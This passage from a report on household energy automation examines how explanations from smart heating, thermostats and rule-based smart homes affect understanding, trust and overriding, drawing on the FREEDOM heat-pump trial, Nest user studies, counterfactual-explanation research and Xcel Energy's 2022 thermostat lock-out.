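| "Your cheap hours are midnight to 7 a.m." | Within minutes | Find them on the bill or ask the supplier |
| "This will save you £3.80 a month." | Weeks later, and only roughly | Compare bills, allowing for weather and visitors |
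| "The grid will be cleaner at 2 a.m." | Never, from inside the home | Rely on someone else's figures |

Someone sitting in a room that the motion sensor registers as empty can immediately reject the resulting advice. After a few such mistakes, she will also know how far to trust the sensor. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiment learned to distrust a bad adviser in this kind of situation.

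A monthly bill provides much weaker feedback. Jones and colleagues warn that real-life feedback may arrive late, depend on many causes or never come, and the bill is both late and affected by many causes. A designer can reduce these problems by stating the day and night prices behind the saving, which the household can compare with its bill before moving any cycles. If the bill shows only one price, the household can easily see that the advice is wrong.

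Few people would spend five minutes finding a bill to check a 12.6p saving on one dishwasher cycle. But the same tariff applies every night, and 365 cycles would save about £46, so it makes sense for the system to request one careful check at sign-up. It would have to request another if the household changed tariff.

A household cannot learn from experience whether the grid was cleaner at 2 a.m., because the lights look the same and the meter counts the same units either way. A supplier could be wrong about this every night without any customer noticing, and customers who had often found the system right about empty rooms might also trust it about the grid. An explanation can name the source of the figure, but most households would still have to trust the figure without checking it. An independent body would be better placed to check it.

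Researchers could test appropriate reliance at home by using the errors that energy systems already make. To identify the wrong messages, they could ask each household which tariff it was on and whether anyone had been in the room, then report responses to right and wrong messages separately. The office study's 70% acceptance rate cannot be divided in this way. If researchers did plant errors, they would have to choose harmless ones. A message to turn off the lamp in an occupied room would briefly annoy someone, but a false promise of cheap electricity at 2 a.m. could lead a family to run a machine while they slept, for no benefit.

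## A heat pump app that explains itself so that people leave it alone

Earlier sections covered requests for people to do something or to approve it. Under automatic control, the system acts first, and its designers may want an explanation to persuade people not to reverse the action. *Explaining smart heating systems to discourage fiddling with optimized behavior*, by Stumpf, Skrebe and colleagues, describes explanations they designed for this purpose. They worked on FREEDOM, a trial of a new kind of heating in 75 homes in the Bridgend area of South Wales.

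### Heating a house before anyone is up

Each home had a hybrid heating system, which combines a gas boiler with a heat pump. The heat pump uses electricity to move heat from the outside air into the radiators. It runs most efficiently when the water in the radiators is not very hot, so it warms a house more slowly than a boiler can. Residents chose the temperatures they wanted at different times of day, and software from PassivSystems decided when to run the heat pump or the boiler.

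According to Western Power Distribution's *Freedom Project Final Report* (2018), the software learned how each house responded to heating and planned the day ahead to reach the temperatures residents wanted at the lowest cost. It often started the heat pump hours early and ran it gently, which is called preheating. The heat pumps' electricity use therefore peaked at around 4.30 a.m. and 2 p.m., well before the grid's busiest hours of 5 to 7 p.m. The software could also provide demand response, which means changing a household's electricity use when the grid is short of power. It could cut a heat pump's consumption to less than 20 watts within a few minutes and let the boiler take over.

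British households commonly turn their heating off or down at night and when they go out (Hanmer, 2017). An ordinary timer schedule sets when the boiler runs, but in the trial the software used the schedule as the time by which the house should already be warm. Someone who has asked for 19°C at 6.45 a.m. and finds the radiator warm at 5 a.m. may conclude that the timer is wrong, or that they are paying to heat the house while everyone is asleep.

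Suppose she turns the heating down and goes back to bed. The house is cold at 6.45, so she turns it up again. The heat pump can't catch up quickly, so the boiler burns gas to supply heat the heat pump would have provided. In a home without a boiler, the heat pump would have to run hotter and less efficiently, perhaps when the grid was busy.

How much an interruption matters depends on the home. At the gas prices of the time, heat pumps in homes with mains gas supplied only 1% to 20% of the heat, depending on the weather, so one interrupted night would have made little difference. In homes that used more expensive bottled or tank gas (LPG), they supplied 78%. Jensen, Kjeldskov and Skov studied eight households whose heating automatically shifted when it used electricity, and found price savings of 6.8% to 16.9%. They also found a conflict between how the system was meant to work and how people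 used it.

### Fourteen people and five imagined situations

Before designing the messages, Skrebe and Stumpf (2017) wanted to know when people would interfere with the heating. In *An exploratory study to design constrained engagement in smart heating systems*, they asked 14 people, only one of whom already used a smart heating control, how they would react to five situations. Each participant sketched the app's screen on paper with a researcher.

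| Situation | Explanation or incentive |
|---|---|
| Coming home cold from a wet walk when the schedule is set to "Out" | The system is heating up, but slowly |
| Waking at 5 a.m. to warm radiators and a humming heat pump | The system is preheating for the morning, which usually takes two hours |
| Finding the house colder than scheduled | Heating is late because of high demand, and a rebate makes up for it |
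| Finding the heating off because of high demand | Turning it up three times in a month forfeits a £5 rebate |
| Finding the house warming up slightly early | Preheating now avoids a period of high demand |

People wanted to interfere when they were uncomfortable or when the system did something unexpected. Nine of the 14 participants tried to stop preheating by lowering the target temperature. Participants worried that preheating would raise their bills without their approval. But in the last situation, all 14 accepted preheating once they appreciated its benefits. One participant said, "Everything can be forgiven if you have received an explanation."

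Skrebe and Stumpf conclude that an explanation has to tell users how an action benefits them, as well as what the system is doing. That is plausible, but the 5 a.m. situation and the last one differed in other ways too. At 5 a.m. the bedroom was hot before dawn, while in the last situation the heating started only slightly early, and participants had probably got used to the idea of preheating by then. When asked directly, 13 of the 14 put comfort before cost, so some of those who accepted preheating without feeling the heat might have rejected it in a real bedroom.

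Seven participants wanted to override the system when it switched off the heating, despite the £5 rebate. One complained, "It has delayed the heating, taken the control away and then offered £5." Some said they would consider changing their energy supplier.

### The preheating message

Stumpf and colleagues identified seven decisions the system made that users might need explained, such as starting to preheat or holding a temperature. They then interviewed the engineers to find out which data the system used for each one. The decision to preheat used seven inputs.

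| Input | How the message refers to it |
|---|---|
| Indoor temperature | By name |
| Outdoor temperature | By name |
| How fast the home heats up | As how well the home holds its heat |
| The user's schedule | Through the target temperature and time |
| The user's balance of comfort and savings | By name |
| Weather forecast for the next 24 hours | Not separately |
| Electricity tariff | Only when the current rate is low |

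The message is a template that the app fills in with the home's own data. Paraphrased, and filled in for a morning when the heating starts at 5, it would read:

> Your home is preheating so that you'll be comfortable this morning. It needs 1 hour 45 minutes to reach 19°C by 6.45. We worked this out from the temperatures indoors and outdoors, how well your home keeps its heat, and your Comfort & Savings settings. Electricity is cheaper at the moment, so heating now is better value.

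This gives a reason and a benefit but doesn't describe the algorithm. A reader learns that the outdoor temperature matters, but not how much earlier the heating would start on a frosty night. The researchers deliberately left out the algorithm because they considered inputs and outputs easier to explain. The target time is probably the most useful part for someone lying awake at 5 a.m. If she is on holiday and plans to sleep until nine, she can see at once from "by 6.45" that the schedule is wrong.

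The design is a *layered explanation*, in which everyone sees a short version and can ask for more. One button opens a graph of the past 12 hours and the next 12, with dashed lines for the future. Users can choose which data it shows, including temperatures, heat source and relative cost. The researchers put text first because participants had disagreed sharply about graphs, and many had found the more complex ones confusing.

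Another button lets the user edit the schedule. This suits someone whose routine has changed permanently, but not someone who wants the heating off for one morning. In the earlier study, people who disagreed with the system mainly wanted to pause the heating, delay it or set its hours directly. The preheating message has no button for any of these, so a user who wants a temporary change has to adjust the temperature elsewhere in the app or edit a schedule that is otherwise correct.

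### Feeling that you understand

Stumpf and colleagues next compared the explanations in an experiment with 60 people, split into four groups of 15. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw text, a graph, or both. Everyone went through five simulated situations: ordinary heating, ordinary preheating, an empty house, preheating before a period of high demand, and heating delayed by high demand.

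The researchers measured two kinds of understanding. *Perceived understanding* is how well people feel they understand the system, which participants rated themselves. *Demonstrated understanding* is how well people can show that they understand it, which the researchers judged from written answers. The two can differ widely. For example, someone who is wrongly sure that the radiators are warm because the timer is broken has high perceived but low demonstrated understanding.

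Explanations improved demonstrated understanding, especially when they included text, but had no significant effect on perceived understanding or trust. With 15 people in each group, though, a comparison of two groups would reliably detect only a very large difference, about one standard deviation.

People who felt they understood the system did tend to trust it more. Perceived understanding had a correlation of 0.609 with final trust and 0.528 with the change in trust during the experiment, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two measures rank people in exactly the same order.

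The explanations improved the understanding people could demonstrate, but the researchers found no sign that this raised trust. The correlation between feeling well informed and trusting the system doesn't show that the feeling causes trust. People who already trust a system may feel less need to question their understanding of it, and people who are comfortable with technology may rate both highly. A designer who relied on the correlation could write messages that make people feel informed, which the empty explanations in the previous section could do just as well.

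The explanations may have changed what people based their trust on. Participants without explanations paid more attention to whether the system behaved predictably, while those with explanations considered what it was doing and whether they agreed, which is a better basis for deciding whether to override it. But the experiment did not measure overriding, so it could not test whether explanations discourage it.

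### What happened in the 75 homes

The researchers gave their designs to the trial's partners as a basis for the app, and planned to gather feedback from real users during the winter of 2017–18. One design included a proposal to record when people tapped "OK" to dismiss a message. But Western Power Distribution's chapters on the controls and on customers report only surveys and focus groups, with no figures on how often people read or dismissed explanations, or on whether they then interfered less.

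The app was popular, and more than three-quarters of respondents found it easy to use. But some residents did not understand why the heat pump ran at unexpected times, and some went outside to check whether it was on. In its summary, Western Power Distribution says that consumers' comfort "was always maintained", yet some people in the focus groups said that overheating woke them at night. The company attributes most complaints about temperature to schedules that residents had set wrongly or not set at all.

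Parrish, Hielscher and Foxon interviewed 14 of the households independently for *Consumers or users?*, and their interviews give a better idea of what explanations can do. Laura (all names are pseudonyms) heard the heating at night and contacted the trial organiser, who told her that running it then would reduce her costs. This mattered to her because she used expensive LPG, and she came to accept the night heating "because I know why", though her husband remained unhappy about it.

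Mike and his wife couldn't sleep when the heating ran at night. After trying several other remedies, he told the app they were on holiday. This stopped the night heating but also prevented the software from planning for people being at home. Mike already knew about heat pumps, so lack of knowledge was probably not the main problem.

Alan had learned that steady heating was more efficient, so he left the night heating on and turned down only the radiator in his bedroom. He still intervened, but because he understood the system, he could make himself comfortable without losing the benefit of steady heating in the other rooms.

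Most of the people interviewed knew little about demand response. Neither the installers nor the trial's leaflets routinely mentioned it. Parrish and colleagues therefore doubt that residents had really accepted the smart controls, since people may not have questioned automation they were unaware of. Many also put odd heating patterns down to "teething problems", and one man thought that people who had received a free heating system shouldn't complain. Few overrides in such a trial would be weak evidence that people trusted the system.

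The reason residents were given was not always accurate. In a leaflet for homeowners, the Freedom Project promised that the system would choose the cheapest way to heat their home. During parts of the trial, however, the researchers gave the software artificially high gas prices to see how it would behave in future, so the option it chose was not necessarily the cheapest for the household. If the app had shown a message during such a test that heating now was "better value", the message would have matched the software's calculation but could have misled the person paying the bill.

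### When a thermostat learns the wrong lesson

The software in the trial learned about the house, while residents set the schedule. The Nest, a thermostat launched in the United States in 2011, also tried to learn the schedule from the temperature changes people made. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 users in 19 households, ten of which also took part in a three-week diary study. The thermostat gave users almost no explanation of what it was learning.

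One man turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who was visiting. His Nest thermostat could detect the change but not the reason for it, so it treated the lower temperature as a new habit. He had been happy with the thermostat six months earlier, but now he was thinking of removing it. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said.

The Nest also had a motion sensor and was supposed to save energy after detecting nobody for about two hours. One user was working at home when it failed to detect him and let the house warm to about 80°F (27°C). He switched the feature off, but for the next six hours he walked past the thermostat once an hour so that it would detect him. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house. He left the feature off anyway, because he expected it to fail again. Another man deleted some temporary settings from his schedule,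 found that the Nest had stopped learning, and assumed it was his fault.

These people were mostly affluent and technically skilled, and many worked in software, so they were better placed than most to work out what the Nest was doing. Nine participants, many of whom kept regular hours, said it had learned their settings well enough, and eight said it had not. Several participants found ways to manage it, such as changing the temperature no more than three times a day so that it had fewer changes to misinterpret.

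Yang and Newman propose *exception flagging*, which would let users mark a change as temporary so that the thermostat doesn't learn from it. They also recommend *incidental intelligibility*, which means brief explanations that appear while people are doing something else. For example, when someone turns the temperature down, the screen could show the question "Just for today, or every Tuesday?" This would let users know that the thermostat learns from such changes, and their answer would prevent a mistake.

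Stumpf and colleagues take the idea of *constrained engagement*, involving users without overwhelming them, from Yang and Newman's study, but they put more emphasis on reducing the number of interactions. Yang and Newman found that savings seemed to come mainly from people who paid attention. One man noticed that his air conditioner was running ten or more hours a day, raised the set temperature by one degree, and saw the running time fall to six or seven hours. The study had no comparison group, and the weather may have changed too, but he could make this adjustment only because he was checking the system.

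### When a household should interfere

If the house is comfortable and the schedule is right, an explanation that persuades someone to leave the heating alone saves them effort and probably some money. But the same explanation can harm someone whose house is cold. In the trial's surveys, 30% to 40% of respondents said they were sometimes too hot or too cold, and changing the temperature solved the problem about 80% of the time. If a message had persuaded these people not to touch the controls, many would have stayed uncomfortable.

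Stumpf and colleagues do allow for disagreement between the user and the system, which they describe as a team. Whether a message supports this depends on its wording. Their sample schedule sets the house to 8°C from 9.45 a.m. to 6.15 p.m., while its occupants are out. Suppose one of them starts working from home on Fridays and forgets to change the schedule. At noon, the message "Your home will be warm by this evening" would encourage her to put on a coat and wait, whereas "Heating is low because your schedule has you out until 6.15" would show her what to correct.

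Counting overrides would make the first message look better, just as counting acceptances can make misleading advice look good. A fairer test would also record whether each household was comfortable and whether its schedule was right. Alan's adjustment to his bedroom radiator would then count as a success.

The software may have been working as intended, but it kept Mike awake. He needed a way to limit heating at night, which Parrish and colleagues acknowledge would make the system less efficient. Participants in the 60-person experiment often asked for more information about costs. If the app had told Mike what a quiet night would add to his bill, he could have decided whether it was worth paying for, without having to pretend he was on holiday.

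## Smart-home rules: saying what caused an action or what would change it

The software that kept Mike awake planned his heating using a model of the house and a weather forecast. Many smart homes instead run on simpler rules that people in the household have written. A rule has one or more conditions and an action, as in "If the living room is below 18°C, turn on the heater." A hub such as Home Assistant checks the conditions and carries out the action without asking, so this is automatic control. A single rule is easy to understand, but a home may have dozens, written by different people, and two rules can send the same device opposite commands.

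Suppose a household has these rules for its living-room heater, and the rule with the highest priority wins when they conflict:

| Priority | Conditions | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (highest) | Guest mode is on | Heater on |
| 2 | A window is open and it is below 10°C outside | Heater off |
| 1 | The room is below 18°C | Heater on |

A resident comes home on a January evening to find the room at 16°C and the heater off. She hasn't noticed that the window behind the curtain is open. A *causal explanation* gives the conditions that led to the result: "The heater is off because a window is open and it is below 10°C outside." A *counterfactual explanation* gives a change that would have led to a different result: "The heater would be on if the window had been closed."

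Most people could easily work out either explanation from the other. But with the causal explanation, the resident has to infer that changing one of the two conditions is enough, and that no other rule is keeping the heater off. If a fourth rule turned it off whenever the electricity price was high, she could close the window and still be cold. The counterfactual explanation gives her a change that would have been enough, so she knows what to do. The system has to check the other rules before it can truthfully give one. She still has to decide whether the change is worth making. If her flatmate opened the window to clear paint fumes, she may prefer to put on a jumper.

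### Surprise as the cue to explain

According to *Cases for Explainable Software Systems* (Sadeghi, Klös and Vogelsang, 2021), people generally need an explanation when a system's behaviour doesn't match their expectations, for example because of an error or a conflict between goals. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) similarly argues that a user who generally trusts a household robot probably asks for an explanation because it did something surprising.

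*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) measured how surprise related to wanting an explanation among 33 people from universities, who read about a kitchen robot behaving oddly. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. If the analysis coded the scale from 1 to 5, the fitted model gives a chance of about 42% for someone who was not surprised at all, 71% for someone one point higher and 89% for someone at the midpoint. The participants gave 120 answers in total, and the analysis does not seem to account for repeated answers from the same person, so these figures are less certain than they look.

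Participants also rated explanations as more useful when they gave the key circumstances behind an action (4.38 out of 5) than when they gave a long list of everything the robot believed (3.88) or only its general goal (1.59). For the heater, the open window is the key circumstance, and "I am saving energy" would be the general goal.

Wang and colleagues turn the finding into a procedure. The robot keeps a list of actions that people expect to follow one another. It explains any action that isn't on the list and then adds it, so the same sequence won't prompt another explanation. A home could use this procedure to explain a heater that starts unexpectedly, but not one that fails to start, because there is no action to check against the list. The procedure also wouldn't repeat an explanation that a resident saw once last winter and may have forgotten.

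A home that explained everything would avoid both problems but create others. In *A Study of Deployed, Low-Cost Intelligent Interactive Systems*, 21 people interviewed about everyday adaptive software tended to think that viewing explanations would not be worth it, and a two-week diary study with 14 people confirmed this. *The Effect of Explanation Design on User Perception of Smart Home Lighting* tested explanations for Philips Hue lamps with 452 people, who liked the idea of explanations but could feel less in control of the lights when they received one.

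### Finding a change the resident can make

*From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) describes a method for generating counterfactual explanations from a home's rules. The paper calls what happened the *fact* and what the user expected the *foil*. It defines a counterfactual explanation as one that contains the smallest change to the system or its surroundings that would have produced the foil.

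The software has to know the foil, meaning what the user expected, before it can look for a change. It predicts this using a method from *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2024). There are three possibilities: the user expected nothing to happen, expected something that didn't happen, or expected a different event from the one that occurred. Trapp and colleagues do not check the prediction. If the resident had wanted the heater to stay off and was puzzled by something else, she would get a correct explanation that didn't answer her question.

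The software next collects the rules that block the foil and the rules that could produce it. It can deactivate a blocking rule by changing just one of its conditions, or override it by activating a higher-priority rule, which requires all of that rule's conditions to hold. Sometimes another rule would immediately undo the change, for example by reopening a motorised window, so the software has to deal with that rule too.

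For the cold living room, this produces three candidates: the window could have been closed, the weather could have been warmer, or guest mode could have been on. The software then checks whether the user can make each change. Trapp's thesis, *Counterfactual Explanations in Smart Environments*, distinguishes changes that users can make directly, those they can make only through another rule, and those beyond their control. For instance, if a rule opens a laboratory door when the manager is on that floor, someone who can't unlock the door might still get in by asking the manager to come there. The weather is beyond anyone's control, so the software drops that candidate if there is a better one.

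It ranks the remaining candidates on four properties. The values here are invented.

| Property | Window closed | Guest mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity: how many changes it takes | 1 | 1 |
| Temporality: how long ago things were last that way | 2 hours | 3 weeks |
| Proximity: how many changes in the home would follow | 1 | 6 |
| Abnormality: whether it restores a normal state | Yes, closed 95% of the time | No, on 3% of the time |

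A standard ranking method called TOPSIS combines these. It imagines a best candidate, with the best value found on every property, and a worst candidate, with the worst values. It then scores each real candidate by its distance from the two:

score = distance from worst / (distance from best + distance from worst)

Closing the window is at least as good as guest mode on every property, so it scores 1 and guest mode scores 0. When candidates are more evenly matched, the result depends on the properties' weights, which users can adjust. A template turns the winning candidate into a sentence.

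None of the four properties measures what a change would cost the resident in money, warmth or effort. The method also never proposes changing a rule, only the conditions that the rule checks. The worked example in *From Facts to Foils* shows both problems. Alice walks into her living room, wants it dark and finds the lamp on. One rule turns it on after 5 p.m. (priority 4) and another after sunset (priority 2). A rule with priority 3 turns it off when the room is empty. The resulting explanation is "The lamp would have been off if the room had been empty." Alice can meet that condition by leaving, but then she can't sit in the dark room as she wanted.

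The explanation also appears to be false. The lamp stays on whether larger or smaller numbers mean higher priority, because the 5 p.m. rule overrides the empty-room rule in the first case and the sunset rule overrides it in the second. The mistake may be in the example rather than the software, but a resident who received such a message would have to leave the room to discover that it was wrong.

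### Seventeen people and six puzzling scenes

In interviews of about 15 minutes, Trapp and colleagues showed six scenes on slides to 17 people recruited through personal contacts. For each scene, participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual explanation and no explanation. Trapp's thesis reports the preferences for each scene.

| Scene | Causal explanation | Counterfactual explanation | Usual first choice |
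|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A speaker starts playing in an office | No meeting is on and someone is in the room | A meeting would have kept it off | Causal |
| 2. A meeting room is locked | It is before 8.30 | It would be open if it was "not before 8:30" | Causal (15 of 17 people) |
| 3. The lights dim before a presentation | Only one person is in the room | Connecting a device to the projector would give full brightness | Counterfactual |
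| 4. The speaker stays silent | No rule ran | It would be on if there was no meeting | Counterfactual |
| 5. Air conditioning runs in an absent flatmate's room | It is sunny and the windows are closed | An open window, plus a door open for over 10 minutes, would turn it off | Counterfactual, by less |
| 6. Blinds stop halfway | Someone pressed the button twice and the plant lights are off | They would go all the way down if the plant lights were on | Counterfactual, narrowly |

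Across all the scenes, participants ranked causal explanations first slightly more often, and few preferred no explanation. They much preferred the wording of the causal explanations, rating it 4.24 out of 5, against 2.94 for the counterfactual ones. For content, the counterfactual explanations scored 3.65 and the causal ones 3.53, which is hardly a difference with 17 participants.

*From Facts to Foils* concludes that people prefer causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactual ones when they want to solve a problem. The evidence for the claim about time pressure is weak. Participants were in a hurry in scenes 1 to 3 because they were about to give a presentation, yet most chose the counterfactual explanation in scene 3. Everyone saw the scenes in the same order, so participants may have preferred causal explanations in scenes 1 and 2 because they needed time to get used to counterfactual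 ones. Trapp acknowledges this possibility in the thesis, which contains no statistical tests.

Whether an explanation gave people something to do seems a better guide to their preferences. Participants favoured the counterfactual version in all three scenes where it described a change they could make (3, 5 and 6). The published paper classifies scene 2's explanation as actionable and scene 5's as not, but the thesis reverses this, which fits the scenes better because people can open windows (scene 5) and cannot make it 8.30 (scene 2). Scene 4 is an exception, since participants favoured the counterfactual version although they had no control over the meeting, but the causal explanation there gave them almost no information.

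Scene 2 is almost purely a test of wording, because both explanations contained the same information. The double negatives probably caused much of the problem, and a template could avoid them by replacing "not before 8:30" with "after 8:30".

Scene 5 comes closest to home energy, and it was the only scene in which all 17 people wanted an explanation. In the scenario, they were worried about the electricity bill. The counterfactual explanation told them how to stop the air conditioning by opening the door and a window while it was sunny outside, but the next scene began with them worrying that the room would get too hot. The software's solution satisfied the rules but didn't account for why people would want the room cool. An off switch, or a suggestion to change the rule so that it ignored empty rooms, would have served them better.

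### SmartEx: different explanations for different people

Trapp and colleagues' software extends SmartEx, a program that generates causal explanations for homes and offices. Sadeghi, Herbold and colleagues (*SmartEx*, 2024) built the program to work with Home Assistant. When someone asks about an action, SmartEx reads the system's log backward from the time of the request. It collects the rules that could have produced the action, then looks for one whose conditions all held and whose other actions happened at the same moment.

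SmartEx can then present that cause in four ways. The *full* view gives the rule, its author and the events that triggered it. The *fact* view gives only the events, the *rule* view gives only the rule, and the *simplified* view shows that somebody's rule was responsible.

In the paper's example, Bob wrote an office rule that mutes the kitchen television during nearby meetings. When he asks why it went silent, he gets the fact view, because he already knows the rule. His colleague Alice, who doesn't know the rule, gets the full view. Dana, a visitor, learns only that Bob set up a rule that just took effect. Her explanation is close to the empty ones described earlier, but it tells her whom to ask.

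SmartEx chooses one of four views by removing unsuitable ones. It filters them in order by what the person is doing, how often they have met the same situation in the past three months, how technical they are, and whether they are an owner, a colleague or a guest. It skips any step that would remove all the remaining views, then picks the most detailed one left. With the heat pump app's layered messages, readers made this choice themselves.

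Under the rules printed in the paper, Dana should not have received the simplified view. Because this was her first encounter with the problem, the rules remove every view except full and fact before SmartEx considers that she is a guest. The printed table simplifies the program's rules, so the program itself may work correctly. The order of these checks still matters in a home, because a visitor who asks about a cold radiator probably shouldn't learn that the owners are away until Sunday.

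Sadeghi and colleagues tested SmartEx in their own laboratory and report one scenario, the muted television, to show that the program works. They did not test it on users. They also assume that rules never conflict, which excludes cases like the cold living room.

### A simulated home and 159 participants

Few researchers have a real smart home to experiment in, so Sadeghi, Scholz and colleagues (2026) built V-SHiNE, a simulated one that runs in a web browser. Participants move through its rooms, operate the devices and attempt tasks. Explanations can appear automatically, only on request, or with a chat box for further questions. The software records what participants do as well as how they rate the explanations, which matters because people often rate empty explanations as highly as useful ones.

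In one example, a participant can't turn off a heater. The explanation is that the room is below 15°C, which suggests waiting. A follow-up question can reveal that the room is cold because the window is open and it is cold outside, so the participant can close the window. An accurate causal explanation can therefore leave out the cause a person can act on. The follow-up also shows that the rule keeps the heater running while the window is open, which a resident paying the bill might want to change.

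The full study of 159 people compared no explanations, fixed explanations, and explanations adapted to the user and the situation. Sadeghi and colleagues found that both kinds of explanation significantly improved people's task performance and their understanding of the system. Adapted explanations were not always better than fixed ones, and their advantage depended on task complexity and users' preferences. The abstract gives no effect sizes.

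This is better evidence than the preferences of the 17 people who ranked explanations, because it measures what people could do with an explanation. It also gives designers a reason to start with fixed messages. To adapt an explanation, the system needs data on who is asking, what they are doing and what they have asked before. A household might reasonably decline to share that data when the explanation is as simple as "a window is open".

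### What makes rules easy to explain

A rule-based system can easily give a faithful explanation, because the rule and the log already contain the reason. It doesn't need feature attribution, the method used earlier to divide a learned model's forecast among its inputs. But a faithful explanation can be factually wrong if the records are wrong. If a broken sensor reports that a closed window is open, "The heater is off because a window is open" still correctly describes how the system reached its decision.

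Rules also affect one another indirectly. One rule might open a window when the air is stale, and the open window might trigger another rule that turns off the heater. Gallo, Maenza and colleagues developed ExplainTAP to help users find these chains, and conflicts between rules, by simulating the conditions in which their rules would run. A household could use it to find the problem before the heater turns off on a cold evening.

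Learned models can have counterfactual explanations too. A program can search for a small change in the inputs that would alter the output, but Trapp's thesis cites a warning that the result may be an unrealistic goal. Even a realistic change may be useless as advice. The dishwasher scheduler described earlier might display this explanation: "We would have suggested 11 a.m. if you had used an appliance yesterday morning." That could be true of the model, but running the washing machine to influence a forecast would waste electricity, whereas closing a window to satisfy the rule also keeps the heat in.

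People may be unable to tell when an explanation of a learned model is misleading. The University of Cologne's *Projects and Theses* summarises a survey of 162 people who saw unreliable predictions on tasks they could hardly judge for themselves. Participants who also saw misleading explanations trusted the system significantly more and were more likely to agree with it.

Many homes will probably combine the two approaches, with a rule such as "If nobody is likely to be home, turn the heating down." The system can trace the rule exactly, but the estimate of whether anyone is home may come from a learned model. "The heating is down because we estimated that nobody was home" makes clear that this was a guess, while "because the house is empty" would present it as a fact.

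## Thermostats that the utility adjusts at peak demand

In many homes, both the household and the electricity company can change the temperature. About four million American households with smart thermostats take part in demand-response programmes, according to Parks Associates' *One in five homes with a smart thermostat are now enrolled*, a market research summary. The utility pays these households to let it turn down their air conditioning when the grid is short of power. They can usually reverse the change, but 22,000 Xcel Energy customers in Colorado were unable to do so in August 2022.

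### How a peak-demand event works

In 2026, Xcel Energy was still recruiting Colorado customers to AC Rewards, a programme that offers them $100 for joining and $25 for each year they stay. The customer registers an internet-connected thermostat, and Xcel can then change its target temperature remotely on days of high demand. Xcel calls each adjustment period an event.

The consultancy Guidehouse evaluated the Colorado programme's 2020 season, and Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022) includes the results. Xcel held 15 events that summer, each lasting four or six hours between 2 p.m. and 8 p.m. on a weekday. If a household normally sets its thermostat to 72°F (22°C), a four-hour event might go like this:

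1. At noon, the target drops to 70°F. This is precooling, which uses electricity before the peak so that the house starts the event cool.
2. At 2 p.m., the target rises to 76°F, four degrees above normal. The air conditioner stops until the house has warmed to 76°F, then runs just enough to keep it there.
3. At 6 p.m., the target returns to 72°F.

The customer can normally leave the event by changing the temperature at the thermostat. With 15 events a year, the annual $25 comes to about $1.67 an event.

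Guidehouse surveyed about 50 new customers and found that they understood the programme's purpose better than its terms. More than two-thirds knew it was meant to ease strain on the grid. But only 10% expected events during the hours stated on the website, and more than half expected a change of two or three degrees instead of four. Most did not know about precooling, which can look like a mistake because the programme is advertised as saving energy but turns the air conditioning up at noon. The website still offered email notices that Xcel had stopped sending.

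### The day the thermostats locked

On 30 August 2022, with temperatures above 90°F (32°C), Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning in his partner's home near Denver. The thermostat displayed a message that the temperature was locked because of an "energy emergency", according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. He could usually override such messages, but this time the thermostat stayed at "78 or 79" (about 26°C).

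Xcel confirmed to Denver7 that 22,000 customers had lost control of their thermostats for hours. That was less than 2% of Xcel's electricity customers in Colorado, who number 1.3 million according to Boston 25 News. Dozens complained on social media, but nobody has reported how many of the 22,000 tried to change the temperature.

Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, said an unexpected outage in Pueblo had coincided with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning. It was the first time in the programme's six years that Xcel had prevented customers from overriding its thermostat settings. Romine stressed that customers had joined voluntarily, for the payments, and had agreed to give up some control.

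Calma (2022) reported in The Verge that Xcel Energy's website warned customers they might be unable to override an event in a rare emergency. The terms Xcel used in Minnesota in 2019 distinguish "Voluntary Events", which customers can leave, from "Mandatory Events", which they can't. Xcel may call a mandatory event only after a "Level 2" alert from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid. Roughly, this alert means that a supplier can no longer meet its customers' expected demand. The terms refer customers to a technical standard for the full definition.

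Talarico said he had no idea that Xcel could lock the thermostat. That is easy to believe even if the Colorado terms were just as explicit, because customers had seen the override work for six years and could easily have forgotten an exception they had once read about. A guest, or an adult who moves in later, may never have seen the terms.

A year before the lock-out, Guidehouse had advised Xcel to explain more clearly to customers why events happen, how often they happen, how long they last and what precooling does. Its list of things to explain did not include events that customers can't leave. Guidehouse also suggested considering a limit on how hot a home could get. In April 2022, Xcel committed to improving its enrolment messages and studying temperature thresholds.

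During the lock-out, some customers reported indoor temperatures of 88°F (31°C). A four-degree change would explain that only if they normally set their thermostats to 84°F. Either Xcel had raised their settings by more than four degrees or their air conditioners could not keep up with the heat. An override would not have helped in the second case, but customers could not find out which explanation was right while their thermostats were locked.

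### A reason without a choice

In an ordinary event, when people can override the change, the reason "energy emergency" could help them decide whether to do so. A healthy person might put up with a warm evening to help prevent a blackout, while someone looking after a sick relative might override the change. Once the thermostat is locked, neither can change the temperature, whatever they think of the reason.

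During a lock, people can still learn from a message that the thermostat isn't broken, and if it includes an end time, they can decide whether to go somewhere cooler. But they can no longer refuse the lock, and their last real chance to do so was when they joined, or later, while they remembered that a lock was possible and could still leave the programme.

| When | What the household needs to know | With an override | With a lock |
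|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | The temperature change, length and number of events; the payment; whether the thermostat can lock and how hot the home could get | Join or decline | Join or decline |
| Before an event | Start and end times, and why the house will first get colder | Opt out or change plans | Change plans |
| During the event | Who changed the temperature, why, and until when | Accept or override | Close the blinds, use a fan or go out |
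| Afterwards | Whether normal settings are back, and why the event was needed | Correct the settings; stay or leave | Stay or leave |

The enrolment page therefore has to state the exception next to the payment, for example: "In a rare grid emergency, we may lock your thermostat for several hours on a very hot day. Please don't join if heat could make anyone in your home ill." A reminder each spring would reach people who had forgotten.

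On its 2026 page, Xcel instead promises "complete control" and tells customers they can "opt out of any event, any time", without mentioning emergencies. Google, which makes one of the eligible thermostats, has told Xcel customers that "you will always remain in control". These statements are accurate if Xcel has given up mandatory events, but if its terms still allow them, customers would be unable to opt out on the kind of day when they most want to.

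Even the ordinary override may have conditions that customers would want to know about before using it. Xcel Energy told South Dakota's utility regulator in *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019) that it tracks how often customers opt out and may change their terms or remove them from the programme.

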